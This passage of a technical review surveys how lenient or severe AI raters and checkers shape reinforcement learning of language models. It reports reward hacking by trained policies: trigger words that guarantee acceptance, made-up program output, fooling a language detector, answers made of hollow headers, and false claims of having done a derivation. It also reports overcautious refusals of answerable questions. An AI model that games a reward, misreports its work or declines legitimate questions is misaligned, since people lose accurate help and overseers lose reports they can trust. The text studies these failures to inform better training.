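A developer could also use the raw scores without subtracting anything. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a constant offset then has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so pushing them all up equally changes nothing. But the policy samples only a few responses at a time. If they score 7, 8, 10 and 10, training makes all four more likely and the responses it did not sample less likely. A large offset therefore makes learning noisier. Subtracting the average score of a whole batch of prompts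 removes the general offset, but if the rater is harsher on some topics than on others, similar noise remains.

PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each response's reward with the prediction. The network can learn the rater's usual severity, and the comparison then cancels it out. If the developer switches to a harsher rater halfway through training, however, the predictions will be too high until the network adjusts, and ordinary responses will score below them.

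Many developers also penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model, and this penalty doesn't shrink when the rewards carry less information. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under a fixed penalty, random errors in pass-or-fail rewards lower the success rate at which GRPO settles, as long as J stays positive. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, which has no penalty, such errors slow learning but do not change where it ends. So when severity lowers J, more training may make up for the loss without the penalty but not with it. Methods that compare each score with a fixed cut-off don't subtract an average, so the whole offset affects training.

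## Where the absolute level of a score decides what is learned

A constant shift in a rater's scores does not cancel out when training compares each score with a fixed value, such as a cut-off, a set reward for saying "I don't know", or the zero a model receives after it stops. A rater one point too generous can then produce a different model from a rater one point too harsh, even if both rank the responses identically.

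### Cut-offs for training data

Developers often have a rater score a large collection of responses, keep those that score above a cut-off, and train a model to imitate them. Suppose the responses' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a developer wants responses of 7 or better.

| Rater | Share kept | Lowest true quality kept | Average true quality kept |
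|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 25% | 7 | 7.9 |
| One point lenient | 50% | 6 | 7.2 |
| One point severe | 9% | 8 | 8.7 |

The lenient rater doubles the size of the training set, but about half of the set is below the developer's standard. The severe rater admits nothing below the standard but discards almost two-thirds of the responses that meet it. If the developer kept the highest-scoring quarter of responses instead of using a cut-off, all three raters would select the same responses.

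Few researchers have varied a rater's severity in this kind of training, but several have varied the cut-off, which has the same effect. Lowering the cut-off by half a point admits the same responses as using a rater that is half a point more lenient.

In an early example, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT scored the accuracy of the 52,002 examples used to train Alpaca, an instruction-following model, from 0 to 5. A cut-off of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples and a cut-off of 4.0 kept about 39,000, so if ChatGPT had scored every example half a point higher, the stricter cut-off would have kept about four times as many. According to GPT-4 and a small human panel, the model trained on the 9,229 examples gave better answers than the one trained on all 52,002. The model trained on 39,000 was about as good as the one trained on everything. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the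 smaller of two models scored lower after strict filtering (38.8%) than with all the data (40.9%).

Newer results are also mixed. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two versions of the same model, one trained on about 2.08 million lightly checked examples and the other on the 1.145 million that passed the strictest filter. The model trained on the strictly filtered data had a higher average over six benchmarks (68.83 against 67.78), but the whole gain came from one set of reasoning tasks, where the score rose by 10 points. The average of the other five fell slightly, and the score on one programming test fell by 6 points.

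*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model on records of another model's attempts at tasks on websites. The trained model completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks when it learned only from the 2,322 attempts that an AI rater had judged successful, and 37.0% when it learned from all 2,999. Using every attempt is like having a rater so lenient that it rejects nothing. The two results differ by about 17 tasks, so some of the difference could be chance.

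*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains. It compares filters for programs that a model wrote for its own training, and concludes that the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, determines how much the model benefits. In the bell-curve example, leniency cuts precision from 100% to about 50%, while severity leaves it at 100%. This suggests that leniency is the more dangerous error when responses are plentiful.

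A strict filter can still do harm by reducing variety. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) took 16 responses from a teacher model, removed the wrong ones, and repeated some of the correct ones to bring the number back to 16. A student model trained on this set performed worse than one trained on all 16 original responses, perhaps partly because of the repetition.

The best cut-off also depends on how much data there is. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked responses by an AI rater's score and trained a model on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Performance rose at first, fell as weaker responses were added, and recovered when the training set became large. A slightly lenient rater could therefore lead to a worse model than either a strict or a very lenient one.

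### Labels of good and bad

Some methods use every response but give each one a label, "desirable" or "undesirable". The best known is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*. Training makes desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely, and it does not need pairs. In the notation of *SLIME* (2026), it reduces these quantities:

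loss for a desirable response = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for an undesirable response = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here r measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, z₀ is a reference point, β controls how sharply the loss responds, and σ is the same function as in the pairwise loss. The weights λ_D and λ_U set the importance of each label. The rater's score does not appear in either formula, so severity affects training only by changing labels.

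With a boundary of 7, the three raters would label 1,000 of the responses in the bell-curve example as follows.

| Rater | Desirable | Undesirable | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 252 | 748 | none |
| One point lenient | 500 | 500 | 248 undesirable responses labelled desirable |
| One point severe | 91 | 909 | 161 desirable responses labelled undesirable |

Half of the responses that the lenient rater labels desirable don't deserve the label, even though its labels are evenly split between desirable and undesirable. The severe rater produces about ten undesirable labels for each desirable one. A developer can offset the imbalance by giving desirable responses ten times the weight, but training would still push the model away from 161 good responses.

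KTO works well on imbalanced data when the labels are correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded 90% of the desirable examples, which changed the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples from 1:1 to 1:10, and found that a small Llama model could still match one trained on pairs. But they left the remaining labels correct, whereas a severe rater could produce the same ratio by mislabelling good work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that KTO works well with a severe rater's labels.

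### The price of a wrong answer

A rater can also be strict about one kind of fault and not another. This is clearest when a model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining is then never better than guessing, since even a wild guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

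They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know", where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model that is 75% sure gains 0.75 points on average from being right and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from being wrong, so it breaks even. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, an error that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the reverse formula, in which a penalty of λ makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of λ/(1 + λ).

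Adding a point to all three outcomes would not affect group-relative training, but Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) showed in *Honesty over Accuracy* that changing only the penalty for a mistake does. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on maths problems for each of several penalties. The last two columns of the table below give each model's approximate score per 100 problems, calculated from the paper's results, if each mistake loses 1 point or 10.

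| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed almost half of the errors and only one correct answer per 100. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but also about 25 correct answers. The second increase is not worthwhile for homework help, but it may be for medical doses.

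Being severe about one kind of fault is a choice about what counts as good work. If one rater takes 1 point off for a factual error and another takes 10, they will disagree about whether a cautious, incomplete answer is better than a complete one with a mistake. Adding the same number of points to every score can't settle that disagreement. An instruction such as "be strict about errors" can change which response wins, as well as lower the scores.

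Training seems to matter more here than telling a model about the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose as much as 100 points for a mistake. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

### When a penalty silences the model

A penalty can also make a model decline questions it could answer. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles at one point before it recovered. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything.

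*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to decline nearly every question. If a model gets so many questions wrong that answering everything loses points on average, the quickest way to improve its score is to answer less often in general. It then also declines more of the questions it could answer, because they share the same general tendency to answer or decline. Once the model declines nearly everything, it rarely produces an answer that could earn a reward, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model also loses its effect.

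The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data, the model's median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When they removed the effect of the hard questions' rewards, the probability stayed at almost 1. A developer watching the average reward would have seen it rise during the collapse, because declining every question scores 0 and answering every question had averaged less than 0.

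The logic puzzles fit this explanation. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of them right, so answering everything would lose points at any penalty above about 5. The trouble appeared at penalties of 10 and 20.

Che and colleagues also found that dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase the intended penalty. Suppose a model declines a question in seven of eight attempts and answers in the eighth. If the answer is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 10, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. If the answer is right, its advantage is +2.65. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty that should require 90%.

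The same division, which enlarges small gaps in reward, may explain an abrupt change in how often models declined to answer in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). The researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and trained separate models with different rewards for declining. When declining also earned −1, the models answered almost everything. When it earned −0.9, they answered far less, although declining then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

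As an alternative, Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The developer then applies the cut-off when people use the model, and can change it without retraining.

### A strict rater and a fixed reward for "I don't know"

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used AI raters and varied their severity, whereas the penalty experiments used known correct answers. In 814 training runs, two models were taught to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the rater accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. A severe rater lowers the rewards for answers but not for "I don't know", so its severity doesn't cancel out even though the runs used GRPO.

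The main rater, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. By default it accepted answers above 0.5, which included 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold until the rater accepted only 50% or 35%. The table shows the trained models' scores on new questions, graded against the correct answers. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and "I don't know" counts as 50.

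| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Rater at its default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Rater accepts 50% | 70.4 | 74.3 |
| Rater accepts 35% | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Known correct answers | 71.4 | 83.7 |

The 50% threshold helped Qwen2.5-7B, which matched the known correct answers about half the time, but hurt Llama-3.1-8B, which matched them more often. (The 70.4 excludes one of six runs, in which the model answered "I don't know" to every question.) The same severity can therefore be right for one policy and too harsh for another. Leniency also increased errors. With the default threshold, Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained on known correct answers.

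The strictest threshold also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. Before training, it correctly named the capitals of 187 such states. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although it still named the capitals of nearly all present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

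The strict threshold turned the rater's small doubts into rejections. The rater gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic but accepted only answers above 0.98. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states in the training data, and the model generalised from those rejections. When rejections were random but led to equally frequent refusals, Llama-3.1-8B still lost about half of the category, so part of the loss came from general strictness and the rest from the concentration of rejections on former states.

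### Scores for every step

A developer can also score each step of a task and add up the scores. A constant offset then counts once for every step, so it has more effect on longer attempts. If a model can finish a task in 3 steps or carry on for 10, the offset is added 3 times to the shorter attempt's total and 10 times to the longer one's.

| Score for each step | Total for finishing in 3 steps | Total for carrying on for 10 | Training favours |
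|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 10 | carrying on |
| −1 | −3 | −10 | stopping |

A rater two points harsher reverses the result even though the quality of the steps hasn't changed. Giving up after one step, for a total of −1, would also score higher than finishing the task. Comparing each total with the group's average doesn't help, because the offset depends on the attempt's length.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2018) identified this bias in imitation learning, where a second network scores how closely each action resembles an expert's. It found that common methods implicitly give zero reward after an attempt ends. Ending the attempt therefore forfeits points if every step earns a positive score, and stops the losses if every step earns a negative one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that positive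 scores can lead a model to loop instead of completing its task.

Language models can have the same problem because they choose when to end a response, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. If a rater gives one score to the whole response, an offset changes the total by the same amount at any length. Scoring each step separately is riskier. In one experiment, *Stop Summation* (2025) subtracted an average step score from each step of a solution, so a solution with more steps lost more points even if its overall reward was the same. The model eventually learned to write everything as one very long step.

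Other ways of combining step scores cause related problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many tiny steps when part of their reward was the share of steps marked correct. When the developers divided the reward by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into a single step.

*Long-MDR* (2026) gives a recent example with an agent that searches for information over many rounds. An attempt gets a total reward of zero if the agent breaks a rule about how many tools it can use at once. Attempts can also lose points for faults such as repeated searches, so one that followed the rule could have ended up with a negative total and scored worse than one that broke it. To prevent this, the developers raise negative totals to zero for attempts that follow the rule. However, an attempt with enough penalties still earns no more than one that broke the rule.

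## What wrong acceptances and wrong rejections do when answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, researchers can test a trained policy without relying on another AI rater, because a sum has a correct answer and a program either works or doesn't. They train the policy on verdicts from an imperfect checker, then test it on new problems against answers they trust. Some add errors of a chosen kind to an accurate checker, while others use a checker that already makes mistakes.

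*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the reward-correctness gap as the difference between the average reward and the share of correct answers. A large gap shows that the checker gives the policy too much reward, but not that the policy has learned anything wrong from it. A policy learns a lenient checker's standard if training makes it produce more of the mistakes that the checker accepts, or if it stops improving once the checker accepts its work.

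### Random errors

A checker's random errors occur regardless of what the response contains. Its systematic errors depend on something in the response, such as its format, so the policy can learn to cause or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that this difference matters more than how often the checker errs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger can halt its progress or ruin it.

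Some models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Rad and colleagues also varied J, the pass rate for correct work minus the pass rate for wrong work. Their programming model started at about 13% and reached 20.8% with an accurate checker, 18.6% with a J of 0.7 and 13.4% with a J of zero. With a J of −0.1, it fell to 0.2%.

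Some of the apparent tolerance may be peculiar to the models and tests that researchers use. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the maths test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

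### Errors that a model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating new sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with a checker that knew the correct answers, and planted a different fault in the checker each time. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%. The table shows how the models did on 500 new sums after training.

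| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common notation for equations | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
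| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models trained with a checker that accepted approximate answers are the clearest example of policies inheriting a lenient standard. After about 50 training steps, nearly all their wrong answers were close enough for the checker to accept. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so the rewards provided little training signal for greater precision.

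The two keywords had different effects because the models associated them with different ways of working. With "Certainly", the models mostly did the usual calculation and included the word. They stopped improving because nearly every answer passed, but they could still add numbers. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. The checker rewarded these answers, so training favored them over careful calculation.

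To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Before training, they measured how often the model used each phrase and the average advantage that an accurate checker would give to responses containing it, which shows whether those responses were better or worse than average. Four examples show how the two measures combine.

| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Share of responses using it before training | Average true advantage | Correct after training |
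|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases accompanied almost equally poor answers, but only rewarding the more common one ruined the model. The model used "let me verify" too rarely for the phrase's reward to outweigh the reward for correct answers, so training made the phrase even rarer. A fault in the checker can also be harmless because the model never triggers it. A different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as it would have with an accurate checker.

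This makes it hard to use the checker's error rate to predict the damage before training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. The new checker was stricter and initially made fewer errors, but the models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. This may be because one-sided errors push the model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

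AI raters have faults of this kind without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to submit almost nothing but a stock phrase, which its AI rater accepted as a correct solution. With another AI rater, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. For this to happen, each rater only had to accept one kind of worthless response that the policy could produce at will, even if it was strict with ordinary wrong answers.

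Exploitation can also be less obvious. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* replaced the tests for computer programs with an AI rater that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a small rater, Qwen3-4B, the policy's average score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores from the rater kept rising. With a larger rater from the same family, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained with the real tests. Both raters correctly predicted over 90% of the passes, but when the smaller one predicted a pass, it was less often right. This is consistent with the policy exploiting the smaller rater's leniency, although there was only one run with each rater and the raters differed in other ways.

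### Correct answers that the checker rejects

A model can learn to avoid a systematic false rejection too, and avoiding it usually does less harm. If a checker rejects correct answers in one notation, the model can switch to another and still be right. This is why the notation fault in the table barely lowered the models' results. The opposite fault, rejecting correct answers that lacked the notation, also had little effect on Qwen3-1.7B, but it lowered OLMo3-7B's result to 84.6%.

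A model can still learn from a checker that is almost always too severe. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then improved, though later than it would have with an accurate checker. OLMo3-7B learned to fool the language detector. The checker's severity therefore changed how the models wrote more than how well they calculated. But if a checker rejects every answer on some topic, the model has no acceptable alternative to switch to and learns nothing about that topic.

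*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied false rejections by a widely used checker that compares maths answers using fixed rules. Of about 226,000 answers it had rejected, 38.5% were correct according to two language models. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with the models on all but one. The most common causes of false rejection were ordinary words in the answer, differences in formatting and alternative notations.

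The same checker made training less efficient. On average, it wrongly rejected about 20% of the responses that two Qwen models wrote during training. Early in training, it found no correct response among the eight for about 50% of the questions, but only 35% actually had none. In the remaining 15% of questions, the model had answered correctly at least once but got no credit. These were often the hardest questions it could solve, where it had the most to learn.

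Xu and colleagues then added a small language model to recheck the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the average test result rose from 51.8% to 54.5%, so natural severity had lowered the policy's result by about 2.6 points in this experiment. The second checker could also have introduced false acceptances, but how often it did so is unknown.

### Is leniency worse than severity?

Rad and colleagues found that, at the same J, their model did slightly better with a severe checker than with a lenient one. They conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous.

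But the severe checker's advantage depends on how often the model's programs are correct. When 13% are correct, as at the start of the experiment, the severe checker pushes the model towards correct programs about 25% more strongly than the lenient one does. If 87% were correct, a level the model never came close to in the experiment, the lenient checker would have the same advantage.

Rad and colleagues' theory also favours leniency late in training. If a checker never rejects correct work, the remaining errors eventually shrink with the square of the training time, so doubling the time cuts them to a quarter. If the checker sometimes rejects correct work, doubling the time only halves them. Rad and colleagues cite this theory as support for their experimental result, but it supports the opposite conclusion.

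In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, too, neither kind of random error was consistently more harmful. Random false acceptances lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 3.4 points, and random false rejections lowered it by 1.5. For OLMo3-7B, false rejections did more harm, lowering the score by 13.5 points compared with 6.1 for false acceptances. The share of correct answers is unlikely to explain the difference, because with their groups of four it changes the relative strength of the two checkers by only about 5%.

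*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes what looks like a more thorough comparison. It trained Qwen3-8B once with each combination of five false-acceptance rates and five false-rejection rates, ranging from 5% to 50%. In ten pairs of runs, the two rates are swapped. The run with more false rejections did better in six of these pairs, worse in three and equally well in one.

The experiment could not have detected a real difference, so its results are not even the weak evidence for severity that they appear to be. For each group of responses, one random draw decided whether to turn every passed test into a failure, and another decided whether to turn every failed test into a pass. When only one of these changes happened, every response in the group got the same result on every test. The rewards were then equal and the policy learned nothing about correctness, so swapping the two rates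 made no difference to the training signal. The differences within the pairs, which were as large as 2.6 points, must be almost entirely chance. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising developers to prioritize avoiding false acceptances, but its current version concludes that the grid does not support a general preference.

A penalty for bad formatting also made the checkers look more alike. A response without a properly marked block of code lost 0.25 points, and the researchers left this penalty intact when they corrupted the verdicts. The policy could therefore still learn to finish its answer and present it correctly when the verdicts carried no information. Even when the researchers reversed all the verdicts in half of the groups, the policy's average score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.599, although the runs varied widely and most of the gain did not last. Some of the apparent tolerance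 of wrong verdicts may be due to better formatting.

Whether random leniency or random severity does more harm depends on the model, the group size and how often the policy is already right, so the evidence does not show that random leniency is generally worse. The case against leniency is much stronger when the policy can learn to cause the errors, because a policy that learns to trigger false acceptances can earn reward for wrong answers, while one that learns to avoid false rejections still has to answer correctly.

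### Programs that pass weak tests

Leniency can also come from tests that miss mistakes. If a developer tests a sorting program only on short lists, a program that fails on long ones will pass every time. This error is systematic and always favours wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether such errors harm the model being trained, and chose the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss before collecting the data.

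Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks in ten separate runs. Five runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other five used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang judged all ten runs on 292 new tasks with the larger kind of test set.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them were only 0.20 points behind on the new tasks. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 that Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. The leniency therefore inflated the training scores without a detectable loss of ability. But training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new tasks of the same kind, so a loss of 0.75 would be more than a quarter of the gain.

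In the archived training records, 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded failed the larger test set. Zhang examined all of them and found that about 48% were really wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits, so the larger test set was sometimes too severe. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test set, so training on those groups could only favour programs that failed it.

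The policy did not learn to produce more programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger test set. These programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and found the same kinds of mistakes.

One possible reason is that the policy had no general trick to learn. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the same word worked on every sum. An incorrect program that passes the tests for one task usually won't help with another, so a policy would have to learn each weakness separately. The models were also small, and a stronger one might find weaknesses they missed.

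Weak tests could still harm the model being trained on the kinds of task where they miss the most errors. On new tasks whose original tests were weak, Qwen models trained with the original tests did 1.60 points worse than those trained with the larger set. But when Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model, training with the original tests did 1.39 points better. Llama-3.2-1B did worse with the original tests, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

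Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps instead of 400, in case exploitation took longer to develop. The share of groups in which every accepted program failed the larger test set did not grow in either model. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the statistical test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points in that model 63% of the time.

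## What models learn from over-generous raters of open-ended work

Open-ended work such as medical advice has no answer key, so researchers check the trained policy with a reference rater. In most of their experiments, when the training rater gave credit too easily, the policy learned to write whatever earned that credit. Its scores from the training rater rose while its answers stopped improving or got worse.

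### A reward made of criteria

In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, called a rubric, and each criterion has a weight. The AI rater decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, and s₁ is 1 if the rater accepts the response on that criterion and 0 if it does not.

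Suppose someone asks about a sore wrist after a fall. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to get an X-ray, 3 for asking about numbness and 2 for suggesting ice. A response that explains when to get an X-ray and suggests ice earns 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7. If it also mentions that falls sometimes affect the nerves, a lenient rater may count this as asking about numbness and raise the reward to 1.

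The rater gives those 3 undeserved points only to responses with a vague remark about nerves, so training makes such remarks more common. A response that asks about numbness earns no more than one that makes the remark. If every response in the group got the extra points, the error would cancel when training subtracts the group's average.

### When two raters' scores move apart

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training rater. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored Qwen's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so developers rarely use such a rater for every response in training. The gap between the two raters is the difference between their scores for the same answers.

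Both scores rose until around step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

A gap in scores may only mean that GPT-4o-mini is a more lenient rater. But as Yang and colleagues argue, a fixed bias moves a rater's curve up or down without changing its shape, so it cannot make one curve rise while the other falls.

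The same is true of a rater with fixed error rates. Suppose a rater accepts 30% of the criteria that responses fail to meet and rejects 10% of the criteria they meet. If the share of criteria that responses actually meet falls from 31% to 25%, the rater's score also falls, from 48.6% to 45%. Its score could rise instead only if its error rates changed as the responses changed.

The errors that change during training could be those of the reference rater, Claude, which might be harsher on the kind of answer that the policy writes late in training. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the responses. By late in training, the policy had learned to produce the appearance of a well-organised answer. Its responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. GPT-4o-mini accepted about 40% of the medical criteria when Claude rejected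 them, while the reverse happened with at most 3.1%.

By then, rewards on the kind of question used in training averaged 98% of the maximum, so the training rater had almost no room left to give a better answer a higher score.

### What earned undeserved credit

A more direct way to study the training rater is to change it and nothing else. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. They used either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the training rater, and three stronger models as reference raters.

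Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training rater had started to accept. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference raters rejected. The error figures in the table are shares of all verdicts on the untrained model's responses.

| Training rater and subject | False acceptances | False rejections | Undeserved share of new credit |
|---|---|---|---|
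| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

GPT-4o-mini's error rate before training greatly understated how much undeserved credit it would give during training. It wrongly accepted about one medical criterion in ten on ordinary responses, but by the end of training about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was undeserved. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Undeserved credit also rose for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although each combination of policy and rater had only one training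 run.

The 53,447 cases of undeserved credit were split roughly evenly among three kinds of error. The rater accepted part of a requirement as the whole, inferred something the response had not stated, or accepted content only roughly on the right subject. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini therefore learned that a partial or implied answer was good enough.

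Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that raters sometimes give credit for content that is missing altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the rater still gives it credit for meeting the criterion.

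A test of how much credit depended on the required content used 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a particular criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each response, one without the content the criterion required and one without generic statements unrelated to it.

| Rater | Kept its credit after losing the required content | Kept its credit after losing generic statements |
|---|---|---|
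| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini withdrew its credit in only 18% of cases after the required content was removed, compared with 7% after only generic statements were removed. If GPT-5.5 did not remove all of the required content, some of the remaining credit may have been deserved. But training Qwen3-8B with either rater raised its rewards while its scores from a panel of three stronger raters fell, as one would expect from such errors. A safe general remark could earn as much reward as the specific information or question that the patient needed. A single error of this kind can raise a response's score from below its group's average to above it, so that training makes the response more likely instead of less likely.

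A policy can also earn credit by saying that its answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the rubric score. They then trained the policy further on rubric-based scores from Qwen3-32B. When a question asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy wrote that it had derived the result, labelled each section clearly and met the rubric's criteria. Qwen3-32B gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that contained actual formulas.

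After 600 steps, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses to science questions. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses, adding an instruction not to credit mere claims of being correct or meeting the rubric. The policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of its reward had depended on the rater crediting such claims.

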